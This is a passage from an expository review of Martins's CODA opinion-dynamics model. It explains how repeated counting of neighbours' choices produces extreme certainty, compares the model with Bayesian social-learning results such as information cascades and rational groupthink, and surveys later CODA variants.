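All these networks are fixed, so an agent that starts deep inside a domain stays there. In the mobility paper, Martins also let agents move. After every f updates, the program swapped the positions of two randomly chosen agents, whatever their opinions, so an agent updated f/2 times on average between moves.

With 5,000 looks between moves, hardly any agents moved during the run, and the usual two extreme camps formed. With 250 to 500 looks between moves, each agent moved once or twice, and moderates became far more common, though some extremists remained. An agent that has gained 200 steps towards A among A-choosers and then moves to the middle of a B domain loses one step at every look. For those 200 looks it keeps choosing A, and its new neighbours keep seeing it do so.

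When moves were still more frequent, the moderates disappeared again. Nearly everyone ended up making the same choice and grew ever more certain of it. At f = 100, or 50 looks between moves, a majority had begun to form after 500,000 updates, and the population was close to full agreement after 2,000,000.

The moderate stage seems to be temporary. Martins reasoned that what matters is how often agents have moved, and tested this with a slow case, f = 10,000, which he ran for 50,000,000 updates. By then each agent had moved two or three times, and the distribution looked like the one for f = 500 after 2,000,000 updates, when each had moved about twice. Both had a hump around undecided and two small peaks left over from the old extremes. After that, one side's lead grew and agreement followed. So movement always ends the division in this model eventually, but at realistic rates that could take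 longer than any dispute lasts.

In the limiting case of a fully mixed population, where anyone may meet anyone, there are no borders, so a small lead for one option spreads until everyone holds it. From then on, agents see only agreement, and 800 more looks take each agent about 800 steps further from flipping, as in the interior of a domain. Martins calls this outcome a consensus, and calls a society extremist only if both choices survive and most supporters of each are extremists. Individual beliefs are just as extreme in both cases, so mixing removes the disagreement between groups without making individuals less certain.

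Which option wins is nearly arbitrary, because when 2,500 agents each start on a random side, one side typically leads by only about 40.

### Contrarians and people who never update

Contrarians, agents who move away from the choices they see, can also break up a domain. Martins and Kuba placed them at random on grids of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 agents, where they made up anywhere from 0 to 100% of the population. As before, each agent had four neighbours and started with an opinion within one step of flipping. The size of the grid made almost no difference.

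The extreme peaks shrank as the share of contrarians rose towards one half. With 10% contrarians, the central peak of moderate agents was already as high as the extreme ones, and at 50% the extremes were little more than a thick tail. A contrarian inside an A domain settles on B, so each of its four neighbours sees one dissenter. If a tenth of agents are contrarians, about a third of the ordinary agents in a domain's interior have at least one contrarian neighbour, and they become certain at most half as fast as the others.

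Extreme beliefs returned when contrarians made up more than 50% of the agents, and the results for a share c of contrarians mirrored those for 1 − c. This happened because contrarians can form a chessboard pattern in which each differs from all four neighbours. Martins and Kuba suspected that the symmetry depended on the grid, so they repeated the all-contrarian case with eight neighbours, where a chessboard would leave every agent with four neighbours who agree and four who don't. The agents instead settled into parallel stripes, where each had six neighbours who disagreed and two who agreed. Their beliefs still grew, at half the speed. Agents on both grids therefore settled into patterns that strengthened their beliefs, though the mirror symmetry was specific to the four-neighbour grid.

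Some runs started with 95% of agents on one side. Without contrarians, everybody ended up on that side. With any contrarians, full agreement was impossible and a minority of extremists always survived. When contrarians outnumbered ordinary agents, the population finished close to a tie whether it started with 50%, 75% or 95% on one side. When ordinary agents outnumbered contrarians, the larger side shrank but the population didn't reach a tie.

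In a last variation, 30% of agents never updated. The others became somewhat less extreme, because some of these fixed agents were inside a domain of the opposite view and kept dissenting there. Martins and Kuba conclude that a modest number of people who like to disagree may be good for a society that wants fewer extremists, although some extremists remained even at the most favourable share of such people.

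### Certain of what?

In the basic simulations, neither option is better than the other, and the agents' starting beliefs are random. The first choice an agent sees a neighbour make is therefore random too, but the agent treats it as the judgement of someone who is right 70% of the time. Every choice it sees later stems from those random starting beliefs. If the program is run again with different random numbers, the same agent in the same place may end up favouring the other option and be 800 steps from flipping. Its certainty reflects only how long and how unanimously its neighbours have agreed.

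If A were the better option, about half of the agents on Martins's grid would be wrong, and those at the B peak would assign the correct answer a probability of 10⁻²⁹⁵.

In *Social Effects in Science*, Martins (2009) built a version of the model in which the agents are scientists choosing between two theories, and theory A is better. Some of them, the experimenters, sometimes observe the world instead of a neighbour, and what they observe always favours A. Each observation shifts their belief as much as seeing one neighbour's choice does. Martins started with half of the 1,024 agents favouring each theory, and varied both the share of experimenters and how often they observed the world.

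Experimenters who consult their own results more than half the time drift towards A, even if all four neighbours choose B. But when only 10% or 25% of agents were experimenters, clusters of other agents kept choosing B, however much weight the experimenters gave their results. The agents in these clusters could learn only from each other's choices, and they became more certain of the wrong theory each time they observed their neighbours. The errors disappeared only when half the population experimented.

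Replacing agents greatly helped the better theory spread. In further runs, only 1% of agents began on the side of A, and the program occasionally replaced a random scientist with a newcomer who held a mild opinion, more likely the view that was then more common. An established supporter of B might need hundreds of contrary looks to switch, but a newcomer needs only one. Over about 1,000 looks per agent, the better theory took over the whole population if experimenters looked at the world more than about a third of the time, and failed to spread if they looked less often.

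The threshold of a third comes from the border arithmetic. Let ρ be the share of an experimenter's looks that go to the world, and suppose one of its four neighbours chooses A. Each look at the world adds a step towards A, and each look at a neighbour loses half a step on average, so the drift in steps is

ρ − (1 − ρ)/2 = (3ρ − 1)/2

which is positive only if ρ is above 1/3. With one supporter beside it, an experimenter above that value comes round to A, and can then support the next one. Below it, the neighbours outweigh the evidence. Martins assumes that experiments never mislead, which flatters the scientists, and he warns against using the model for quantitative predictions.

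## Is the growing certainty what Bayes' rule requires?

Bayes' rule does not require the growing certainty, although every step of the arithmetic is correct. In his first CODA paper, Martins called the update "probably a good approximation for the opinions of rational agents" because he had derived it from Bayes' rule. But the derivation covers only one observation of one neighbour's choice. CODA agents apply the update to every observation as though each were independent evidence, which is almost never true after the first few.

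### What a second look is worth

Suppose the mother who is 55% sure of school A sees the boy next door in A's uniform on Monday, and sees him in it again on Tuesday. With two observations, Bayes' rule multiplies her prior odds by two likelihood ratios:

new odds = prior odds × P(Monday | A better) / P(Monday | B better) × P(Tuesday | A better, Monday) / P(Tuesday | B better, Monday)

Monday's ratio is 7/3, as before, and raises her belief to 74%. Tuesday's ratio compares how probable the second sighting is in the two cases, given Monday's. The boy was going to wear the same uniform on Tuesday whichever school was better, so the ratio is one and she should stay at 74%. A CODA agent ignores Monday's sighting when calculating Tuesday's ratio, so it multiplies the odds by 7/3 again and reaches 87% on Tuesday and 99.98% after two school weeks.

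Multiplying by 7/3 each time would be right if she had seen ten different children whose parents had each judged for themselves. The required property is conditional independence, which means that one family's choice would not help predict another's if you already knew which school was better.

Agents deep inside a domain in the 2008 simulation had looked at each of their four neighbours about 200 times. If the neighbours are independent and each is right 70% of the time, their choices justify four steps, which take an undecided agent to 96.7% certainty. The other 796 or so steps came from looking at the same four neighbours again.

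Seeing the same choice again does sometimes give an observer new information. If the boy is still at school A three years later, his parents have had time to judge the teaching and could have moved him. The later sighting then adds a little evidence in favour of school A, though less than a new family's choice would.

Independence also fails when the neighbour is copying the observer. Suppose the mother chose A first and the neighbour knew it. Such neighbours copy her half the time and otherwise follow their own judgement, which is right 70% of the time. If A is better, the neighbour picks A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If B is better, the neighbour picks A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Agreement therefore multiplies the mother's odds on A by only 1.31 instead of 2.33, and adds 0.27 to her log-odds instead of 0.85. Disagreement keeps its full weight, because only a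 neighbour who judged for herself could have disagreed. If the neighbour always copies, agreement leaves the mother's odds unchanged.

Martins built the same asymmetry into his 2012 version of CODA, but that version also gives the hundredth observation of a neighbour's choice as much weight as the first.

Neighbours can also copy one another. Suppose the mother sees three families choose A, looks at each once, and has influenced none of them. A CODA agent in her place would go from 55% to 94%. If two of the families followed the third, she has seen only one independent judgement and should be at 74%. To correct for this, she would need to know who chose first and who was watching. Looking less often would not help.

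### Five friends with one tip each

Martins's simulations started with random opinions, so neighbours were never right 70% of the time. A smaller example in which α = 0.7 is accurate shows the effect of the independence assumption alone.

Five friends are undecided between the two schools. Each hears one private tip, which has an independent 70% chance of being right. Three tips favour A and two favour B. The friends announce their choices at the same time, each following their own tip.

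Three tips for A and two for B add up to one step towards A, so the evidence in the room justifies a 70% belief in A. After the announcements, every friend holds that belief. A friend with an A tip starts one step towards A, hears two As and two Bs, and stays put. A friend with a B tip starts one step towards B, hears three As and one B, and moves two steps towards A, so she also ends one step towards A. So far the CODA update matches what a perfect Bayesian would do.

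All five now favour A, and they announce their choices again. Each hears four As, so a CODA agent adds four steps and rises to 98.6%. But the friends could have used the previous round to predict all four announcements. They would have heard the same thing whichever school was better, so the right response is to stay at 70%.

| Exchange | CODA agent's steps towards A | CODA agent's belief in A | Belief the evidence justifies |
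|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 5 | 98.6% | 70% |
| 3 | 9 | 99.95% | 70% |
| 4 | 13 | 99.998% | 70% |

For a friend whose own tip favoured A, two of the four extra steps in the second exchange come from friends repeating their choice of A, and two come from friends who have just changed from B to A. Those two changed because they had heard three people choose A, including the friend who now counts their change as support. A friend who spotted the repetition and counted only the two changes would still end up at 92.7%.

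Five such friends split three to two in 44% of cases, and the majority is then right seven times out of ten. After four exchanges, CODA agents in these split groups expect to be wrong about once in 61,000 cases, but they are wrong in three out of ten.

If all five tips had favoured A, everyone would have gone to five steps, or 98.6%, after the first exchange, and this time that figure would have been correct. Five tips of this quality can't justify more certainty, yet CODA agents reach 99.95% at the next exchange.

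The later announcements are more accurate than the early ones, because after the first exchange everyone follows the majority, which is right 84% of the time, against 70% for a single tip. A friend who had missed the first round could learn a lot from any one announcement in the second, but someone who heard the first round learns nothing new from it. The correct update depends on how much a neighbour's choice adds to what the person already knows, whereas α measures only how often the neighbour is right.

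### The same tips in a queue

Agreement among people who copy one another does not have to produce certainty. Suppose the friends choose one at a time, and each hears the earlier choices but not the tips behind them. The first friend follows her tip, so the second can work out what it was. If his own tip agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is exactly balanced, and we assume he follows his own tip. So if the first two both pick A, the third friend knows that both had tips for A. Even if her own tip is for B, the evidence still favours A by one tip, so she picks A either way.

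The others therefore learn nothing about her tip from her choice, and the fourth friend is in the same position she was in. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines an information cascade as a situation in which people do best to act regardless of their private information. Cascades form quickly, and in this set-up one is certain to form eventually.

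An outsider who sees only the choices should be at two steps, or 84.5% sure of A, when the cascade starts. Later choices of A don't change that figure, even the thousandth. People in the queue can add their own tip to it, so none of them is ever more than 92.7% sure. The ceiling depends on how people break ties. In the model by Bikhchandani and his co-authors, a person with balanced evidence tosses a coin, which makes the second choice weaker evidence, so public belief stops at about 75%. Under either rule, public belief equals the share of cascades that turn out to be right.

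The friends will still be wrong quite often, and the order of their tips matters a great deal. If the five choose in the order B, B, A, A, A, all of them pick B, although three of the five tips favour A. Of the other nine possible orders, five produce a cascade on A by the time the last friend chooses, and four produce no cascade. A slight difference in ability also matters. If the first friend's tip is right 71% of the time, the second friend will defer to her even when his own tip disagrees, and so will everyone after him, so every choice depends on her tip alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy, used by the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, whose judges voted in reverse order of seniority.

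Cascades are also easy to break. If a hundred people in a queue have picked A and somebody then reveals one extra tip in favour of B, public belief in A drops from two steps to one, and the next person with a B tip will act on it. A CODA agent that had watched the same hundred choices would need to see a hundred contrary ones before becoming undecided.

*Learning to Unlearn* (2025) compares a rational observer with a naive one, who treats each choice in the queue as an independent signal. Both start to follow the crowd after two matching choices. From then on, the rational observer's log-odds stay constant, while the naive observer's change by a fixed amount with each further choice. When 20 people in a row have picked A, a rational outsider is 84.5% sure that A is better, while a naive one puts the chance that A is worse at one in 23 million. Herding therefore does not by itself produce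 extreme confidence. Because both kinds of people would have made the same choices, a run of identical choices is not evidence of extreme confidence either.

### When people keep learning

People in a cascade act once, on a single piece of private evidence, but neighbours usually keep acting and learning. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2021) studies agents who do both. In every period, each agent receives a new private signal about which option is better, makes the choice that looks best, and then sees what everyone else chose. The agents are perfect Bayesians who know how the others reason and account for every dependence between their choices.

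These agents all find the right answer eventually, because their own signals would be enough. A lone agent's probability of error shrinks exponentially over time, and when n agents share their signals, it shrinks at n times the rate. Agents who see one another's choices but not signals learn much more slowly. When the signals are normally distributed, scattering around the truth in a bell curve, a group of any size that observes only choices learns more slowly in the long run than four agents who share their signals. In a group of 1,000, at least 99.6% of the private information is wasted.

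Suppose A is better but by chance everyone picks B in the early rounds. An agent whose own signals begin to favour A must weigh them against the fact that nobody else has switched. If somebody else had strong evidence for A, that person would probably have switched by now. So each further round of agreement is some evidence for B, and the private evidence an agent needs before dissenting grows in proportion to how long the consensus has lasted.

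*Rational Groupthink* implies that, with normal signals and a group of n, one more round in which everyone else repeats the consensus provides, in the long run, (√n − 1)/(√n + 1) times as much evidence as an agent's own new signal does on average.

| Group size | Learning speed if agents share signals (one agent alone = 1) | Learning speed if they see only choices, at most | Worth of one more unanimous round, in average private signals |
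|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.9 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 25 | 2.8 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.98 |

Agreement in any later round is weaker evidence than one ordinary signal of one's own, however many people agree. A CODA agent in a group of five would count the same round as four new, independent judgements.

The wrong consensus eventually breaks because an agent's own signals gain weight faster, on average, than the others' agreement does. It lasts only while everyone's evidence is weaker than usual. Even so, Harel and colleagues prove that when a consensus on the wrong option, B, has lasted a long time, each agent's private signals taken alone point strongly to the right option, A. Their equations also imply that each agent's evidence for A then nearly cancels the weight of the others' agreement on B, so confidence in B does not grow steadily. By contrast, the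 log-odds of a CODA agent surrounded by B-choosers move towards B by a full step each time it observes a neighbour.

The loss begins early. In another version of the model, Harel and his co-authors divided a fixed amount of information among more and more agents. As the group grows, it becomes nearly certain that everyone will repeat the first round's majority choice for any fixed number of rounds. That majority is right at most 84% of the time, whereas agents who pooled their signals would be right 84% of the time after one round and about 98% after four.

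These results assume that everyone sees everyone and that nobody plans ahead. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2023) drops both assumptions. Its agents see only their neighbours and may make a worse choice today to learn more from them tomorrow. If each private signal is right 90% of the time, agents in a connected network of any size and shape still learn at most ten times as fast as an agent learning alone.

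Later work showed that rationality isn't the obstacle either. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, proved that for any number of agents, any network and any strategies, including simple rules of thumb, at least one agent learns no faster than a fixed limit. For two options and signals that are right with probability p, the limit is

(2p − 1) ln(p/(1 − p))

This is the CODA drift formula with an agent's own signals in place of its neighbours' choices. At p = 0.75 it gives 0.549. The figure for an agent on its own is 0.144, so four agents who share signals reach 0.576, slightly more than the formula gives.

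Brandl traces the limit to a conflict between being right and informing others. An agent that wants to be right should go along with a well-informed majority, but to inform others it must sometimes follow its own signals against the majority. Some agents can do better if others do worse. If half the group always act on their latest signal alone, the other half can learn very fast from those choices, but the first half never improve. Brandl also found strategies that bring everybody close to the limit in a large network. Each agent follows its own signals when they are decisive and otherwise copies the most popular choice of the previous round. Selfish agents wouldn't keep to these strategies, because each would do better by always copying.

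Rational agents learn much more slowly when they see only their neighbours' choices. CODA agents also see only choices, but they become certain without any evidence to learn from.

### Reusing a correct first answer

Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions*, modelled this mistake. Their agents receive private evidence once, at the start, and work out the correct Bayesian response to their neighbours' first reports. In every later round they reapply the same formula, as if each report were a neighbour's first. Rahimian and Jadbabaie base this on a psychological theory in which slow thinking works out the formula and fast thinking then uses it out of habit. Whether people behave this way has to be tested by experiment.

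The outcome depends on what the agents report. In one version, they estimate a quantity and each reports a number. If their evidence is normally distributed and of equal quality, and they have no strong prior views, the correct first response is for each agent to average its neighbours' numbers with its own. As in other averaging models, nobody becomes extreme, though the evidence of well-connected agents counts for more than it should.

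In another version the agents choose among a few options and report their exact probabilities. If they began undecided, the correct first response is to add their neighbours' log-odds to their own. Among the five friends, the tips add up to one step towards A, so everyone correctly arrives at 70%. In the next round each friend adds up five reports of one step and gets five steps, and the following rounds give 25 and 125. CODA agents in the same room went from one step to five, nine and 13. After the third exchange, at 25 steps, the friends who report exact probabilities think there is one chance in 1.6 billion that A is worse.

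Agents who count the same evidence repeatedly become extreme faster when they hear their neighbours' exact probabilities than when they see only choices. A reported probability moves an agent further the more confident the neighbour is, whereas a choice always moves the agent by one step. This suggests that the extreme beliefs in CODA come from the repeated counting rather than from agents seeing only choices.

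With more than two options, the same process eliminates all but one. Suppose the five friends are choosing among three schools and their pooled evidence justifies beliefs of 40%, 35% and 25%. If they reuse the formula, their beliefs become 62%, 32% and 6% at the next exchange, then 97%, 3% and almost 0% at the one after that. Rahimian and Jadbabaie prove that in any network where every agent can reach every other through some chain of contacts, all agents come to assign zero probability to every option except the one with the most support (or those tied for it). A Bayesian who saw all the private evidence would consider the other options less likely but would not rule any of them out.

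The group may become certain of the option its evidence counts against, because each agent's tip is weighted by the agent's position in the network. Take a committee of 17 in which 16 members talk only to the chair. Nine members have tips for A, and the chair and the other seven have tips for B. The evidence favours A by nine tips to eight, which justifies a 70% belief in A. But in this network the chair's tip counts four times as much as a member's, so B wins by eleven to nine and all 17 become certain of B. If everyone has the same number of contacts, all the tips count equally and the group becomes certain of the option the evidence favours, though the certainty is just as unfounded.

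Rahimian and Jadbabaie call this group polarisation, and it fits Sunstein's definition, since members who lean one way end up leaning further that way. They trace it to agents' failure to allow for neighbours who have influenced one another or have already been influenced by the agent. CODA agents show the same naivety, but the mathematics differ and neither result depends on the other.

### A cheap rule that is right the first time

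People who use a rule like this have a reasonable excuse. To discount a neighbour's choice properly, an agent must work out what the neighbour has seen, what the neighbour's other neighbours have seen, and how much of that came from the agent's own earlier choices. It must do this for every set of private signals that could have produced what it has observed. Economists who tried the full calculation got no further than networks of two or three people.

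Computer scientists have shown that the problem itself is hard. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (2017) examines agents who repeatedly see one another's choices and must work out their own best choice. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018) reaches the stronger conclusion stated in its title. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and no known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time. There are exceptions, such as networks with only one route between any two people, because information can't return to someone by another path.

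The CODA update, by contrast, takes one addition and is correct the first time. Someone who looks once at each of a few unconnected neighbours and then decides will do as well as a perfect Bayesian. Even the five friends who kept counting picked the option the evidence favoured, so someone who saw only their choices would have found nothing wrong.

However, the hardness results concern computing the exact answer in the worst networks, and CODA agents go wrong even in easy ones. In a room where everyone hears everyone, people can tell without a difficult calculation that an unchanged announcement from the same person is not news, just as the mother can discount a uniform she saw yesterday. An agent could avoid much of the error by remembering whose choice it had already counted, and several modified versions of CODA discount repetition with little extra computation.

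Difficulty would also excuse a rough answer more readily than a predictably biased one. An agent that can't work out how much of its neighbours' agreement is an echo still knows that some of it probably is. Each time it counts the agreement at full value, it errs towards overconfidence, and the errors add up as it keeps looking. The defence that the rule is right the first time applies to at most four of the 800 steps that agents inside a domain took in the 2008 simulation.

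Too much confidence can do harm even when the choice is correct. Martins tracked log-odds as well as choices because any decision more complicated than naming the better option depends on the exact probability. The response to new evidence depends on it too. Suppose that after four exchanges the five friends consult an inspector who is right 95% of the time and has heard none of their discussion. The inspector recommends B. Friends who had stayed 70% sure of A would now be 89% sure of B. CODA agents, at 13 steps towards A, would make the correct Bayesian adjustment and remain 99.97% sure of A.

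## What happens when agents discount repetition or ask a different question?

Martins accepts that his agents become far too sure. Between 2009 and 2024 he published a series of CODA variants, most of which change one assumption about how agents interpret a neighbour's choice or what they try to find out. An agent's certainty and its resistance to contrary observations rise together in the basic model, but often do not in the variants.

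### Remembering a neighbour's last choice

The most direct repair is to let agents remember what they have already seen. In Martins (2023), in *Memory CODA*, an observer who sees a neighbour repeat a choice weighs two explanations. With probability μ the neighbour is only repeating an old choice, and would have done so whichever option were better. With probability 1 − μ the neighbour has judged afresh, and is right with probability α. If the repeated choice is A, then

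P(neighbour repeats A | A better) = μ + (1 − μ)α

P(neighbour repeats A | B better) = μ + (1 − μ)(1 − α)

and the observer's log-odds rise by the logarithm of the ratio:

ln[(μ + (1 − μ)α) / (μ + (1 − μ)(1 − α))]

This step equals the ordinary step ν at μ = 0 and zero at μ = 1. With α = 0.7 and μ = 0.5 it is 0.27, the same as for a neighbour who copies the observer half the time.

Each repeat also makes the observer more suspicious. Someone repeating from memory is certain to choose A again. Someone judging afresh chooses A again with probability pα + (1 − p)(1 − α), which lies between 1 − α and α, and Martins replaces it with one half. By Bayes' rule, the odds on μ then double with every repeat. If μ starts at 0.5, it rises to 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and 16/17, and the first five repeats add 0.268, 0.160, 0.089, 0.047 and 0.024 to the log-odds. Each addition is soon about half the one before, so even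 endless repeats add only about 0.61 in total, less than the 0.847 from the first observation.

The mother who saw the boy next door in A's uniform is at 74% after Monday. She should stay there, but she rises to 79% on Tuesday and never passes 84%, however many times she sees him again, so memory removes most of the error.

Replacing the probability with one half also hides a bias. For an agent already sure of A, Martins's exact formula multiplies the odds on μ by 1.4 when a neighbour repeats A and by 3.3 when a neighbour repeats B, so the agent would become suspicious of stubborn opponents much faster than of stubborn allies. If μ starts at 0.5, endless repeats by an ally would add 1.05 to the agent's log-odds, while endless repeats by an opponent would subtract only 0.42.

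With memory, each neighbour can add only a limited amount to an agent's confidence, so that confidence now depends on how many neighbours the agent has. The table shows the smallest doubt about A that the mother can reach if all her neighbours choose A for ever, with α = 0.7.

| Starting μ | Smallest doubt, 4 neighbours | Smallest doubt, 12 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (basic CODA) | no limit | no limit |
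| 0.05 | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 10²¹ |
| 0.5 | 1 in 420 | 1 in 50 million |
| 0.95 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 52,000 |
| 1 (repeats ignored) | 1 in 37 | 1 in 32,000 |

These figures follow Martins's derivation, which gives the first look full weight. His general formula applies the starting μ to the first look as well, which would lower the agents' confidence further.

Martins simulated 1,600 agents on a 40-by-40 grid, with about 20 looks each and μ starting at 0.05, 0.5 or 0.95. With four neighbours, opinions were weaker when μ was higher, though two extreme peaks remained in every case. With 12 neighbours, opinions also weakened, but even at μ = 0.95 they spread almost as far as in the runs with little memory. This is because agents looked at each of the 12 neighbours fewer than two times on average, so most of what they saw was new. Longer runs would have separated the two networks further, since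 agents with four neighbours had already learned nearly all they could from them.

Martins predicts from this that people with fewer friends should hold weaker opinions, except where they face intense indoctrination. He leaves the prediction for others to test. It has a weakness, because an agent with memory discounts a neighbour who repeats himself but not one who copies another neighbour. If 12 friends all took their view from one of them, the agent still counts 12 separate judgements.

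Memory also makes agents more open to outside evidence. Suppose μ starts at 0.5 and the mother has seen all four neighbours choose A any number of times. Three independent inspectors who favour B, each right 95% of the time, could still persuade her to choose B. A CODA agent 800 steps from flipping would need about 230 such inspectors.

Her own neighbours, however, may never be able to change her mind. When a neighbour switches to B, Martins resets the memory, so the new choice counts in full and its repeats then fade. Over time, the neighbour's support for B subtracts 1.46 from her log-odds, exactly what their support for A once added, so the neighbour ends up counting for neither side when they ought to count for B. If the mother has seen each of the four choose A half a dozen times, and all four then switch for good, her log-odds fall back towards their initial 0.20 but stay above zero,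 so she still favours A. A basic CODA agent in her position would eventually switch.

### Allowing for one's own influence

In Martins's 2012 version of CODA, agents suspect their neighbours of copying them. He scaled the steps so that a disagreement counts 1 and an agreement counts S. In the basic model, S = 1. If α = 0.7 and an agent thinks its neighbours copy it half the time, S = 0.27/0.85, or about 0.32. A value above 1 means the agent expects its neighbours to disagree with it.

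If a share q of an agent's neighbours agree with it, its average gain per look, in units of one disagreement, is

qS − (1 − q)

On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, an agent on a straight border has three allies, so it becomes more certain only if S is above 1/3. An agent at a corner has two allies and needs S above 1, and an agent with one ally needs S above 3.

Martins ran the model on a 50-by-50 grid with wrapped edges for values of S from 0.01 to 10, and the patterns fit these thresholds. At S = 10 no clear domains formed. An agent with one ally and three opponents still gained 1.75 units per look, so agents in mixed neighbourhoods kept their opinions and grew surer of them even when most of their neighbours disagreed. At S = 1 the usual domains appeared, with long borders, and at S = 0.1 they were larger. At S = 0.01 the grid split into two zones with ragged borders, and each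 opinion kept spreading into the opposing zone. Most of these advances failed, because the agents who had just switched were easy to switch back, while those deeper inside the zone had long agreed with their neighbours.

Full agreement emerged at low S, but slowly. After an average of 500,000 looks per agent, all 20 runs at S = 0.01 had reached it, as had some at S = 0.1. On a smaller grid of 400 agents, some runs at S = 0.4 agreed after 5,000,000 looks each. Martins attributes this to the grid's small size, which lets chance fluctuations spread across all of it. He notes that these times are far longer than any real society would have.

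The longer the run, the smaller S must be before the agents behave like those of the voter model. Agreement can add at most TS units over T looks, so if S is well below 1/T, even an agent that has seen only agreement can change its choice after one disagreement. For a run of 800 looks, S would have to be well below 0.00125, and few people can think their neighbours are that eager to copy them.

Between these extremes, discounting agreement can leave more agents with strong opinions. At S = 0.5, an agent in the interior of a domain gains half a unit per look, so after 800 looks it is 400 disagreements from flipping instead of 800. But the domains are larger, so more agents are in interiors, where all their neighbours agree with them. Martins infers this from the falling share of links that join agents who disagree, but doesn't show the distribution of opinions, so the size of the effect is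 unclear.

In *Agent Mental Models and Bayesian Rules as a Tool*, Martins (2024) examines the opposite attitude, in which agents suspect the people who disagree with them. Suppose an agent who favours A thinks that 80% of people are honest and right 60% of the time, while the other 20% back B nine times in ten whatever the truth. Seeing a neighbour choose A adds 0.386 to its log-odds, and seeing one choose B subtracts 0.278. Both steps are smaller than the ordinary 0.405 because the agent trusts its neighbours' judgement less. After seeing 50 choices of A in a row, it is therefore slightly less certain than a basic CODA agent, giving B a probability of one in 240 million instead of one in 640 million. But it would then take 70 choices of B to change its mind, compared with 50 for the basic agent.

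Martins simulated such agents, who gave agreement 1, 1.5 or 2 times as much weight as disagreement. He placed them on a 40-by-40 grid, where each agent had 12 neighbours and made about 50 observations. The more the agents discounted dissent, the further the extreme groups were from switching sides and the fewer moderates remained.

In a related version, each agent had a fixed bias towards one option, regardless of its current choice. When agreement with the bias counted double, about a quarter of agents still ended up choosing the other option because their neighbours outweighed the bias. When Martins first rewired the network so that most links joined agents who agreed, almost no agents ended up choosing against their bias.

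### Saying how sure you are

Since CODA agents cannot see how confident their neighbours are, it seems natural that letting them say so would help. Martins (2015), in *Thou shalt not take sides*, tried it. His agents still want to know which of two options is better, but each hears the neighbour's exact probability. They assume that people tend to state higher probabilities for the better option, and this gives a likelihood ratio equal to the neighbour's odds raised to a power k, which measures how informative the agent thinks such statements are. In log-odds, the update is

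new l = l + k × (neighbour's l)

With k = 1, this is the addition that Rahimian and Jadbabaie's agents repeated. Suppose two neighbours are each 55% sure of A, on separate evidence. If they tell each other their probabilities, both should move to 60% and stay there. The table shows what happens if they keep talking and treat every statement as new, and if they see only each other's choices, with α = 0.7.

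| Exchange | Belief in A if they see choices | Belief in A if they state probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 60% |
| 2 | 87% | 69% |
| 3 | 94% | 83% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 99.9997% |

Stating doubt helps at first. But once the neighbour is more than 70% sure, her statement moves the listener more than her choice alone would, and from then on each person's growing confidence increases the other's. Even when the neighbour honestly says "69%", part of that confidence comes from what the listener told her earlier, and the listener has no way to separate that part from the evidence.

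On a grid where each agent had four neighbours, the log-odds of Martins's agents grew about 2.7 times per look and reached about 10²¹⁵ after 500 looks, compared with around 430 for basic CODA agents. After five looks, some opinions were as extreme as CODA agents would hold after 100. *Thou Shalt Not Take Sides*, the published version of the same paper, reports that after 20 looks the largest log-odds were around 200 million and the standard deviation was 34 million.

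The variation stops the domains from freezing. Suppose an agent whose log-odds are 1,000 in favour of A hears from a neighbour whose log-odds are 2,000 in favour of B. With k = 1, the agent ends up at 1,000 in favour of B, so one conversation changes its mind and leaves it just as certain. Domains therefore form as usual but keep moving until one option takes over the whole grid. In this one respect agents are easier to change than in basic CODA, although only a neighbour with comparable certainty can change them, and no ordinary expert is that certain.

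### Looking for a mixture

Agents in averaging models also hear exact numbers, yet they do not become extreme. Martins thought the difference might lie in the question agents ask. CODA agents assume that one option is better and the other should lose, and he calls them wishers because they wish for a single answer. Agents in averaging models look for a value on a scale, and he calls them mixers. For example, a family dividing its holidays between the sea and the mountains could be satisfied with three weeks of one and one of the other.

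To isolate the effect of the question, Martins made mixers that see only which option a neighbour thinks should have the larger share. Each mixer keeps a count for A and a count for B, both starting at about one, and adds one to the matching count whenever it sees a neighbour's choice. Its best estimate of A's share is the A count divided by the total. The counts are the parameters of a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion.

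A mixer chooses A when its A count exceeds its B count. Each A it sees adds one to the difference between the counts and each B subtracts one, as happens with a CODA agent's distance from flipping. If a population of mixers and a population of CODA agents start at the same distances and observe their neighbours in the same order, they make the same choices at every moment, so the same domains form in the same places.

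Mixers and wishers reach very different probabilities from the same choices. Suppose an agent has seen 465 choices of A and 35 of B. As a mixer, it estimates the right share of A at 466/502, or about 93%. As a wisher, it is 430 steps from flipping, which at α = 0.7 leaves a doubt of about 10⁻¹⁵⁸. Martins compares the 93% with a doubt of around 10⁻³⁰⁰, which fits the 800-step agents of his first simulation better than this agent, but the contrast is stark with either figure. Both the mixer and the wisher would need to see 430 more Bs than As to become evenly balanced.

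The 93% depends on the 35 dissenting observations. A mixer inside a domain, where everyone agrees, estimates 99.8% after 500 observations, and its estimate keeps rising more and more slowly. The estimate of a mixer on a straight border, where three neighbours in four choose A, settles near 75%.

To compare all the combinations, Martins let everyone meet everyone and averaged 20 runs of each. Wishers' certainty, measured in log-odds, grew linearly when they saw choices and exponentially when they heard probabilities. For mixers who saw choices, the log-odds of their estimate grew only logarithmically, and mixers who heard exact estimates stayed around one half. He concludes that the desire for one right answer produces extreme beliefs more than the form of communication does.

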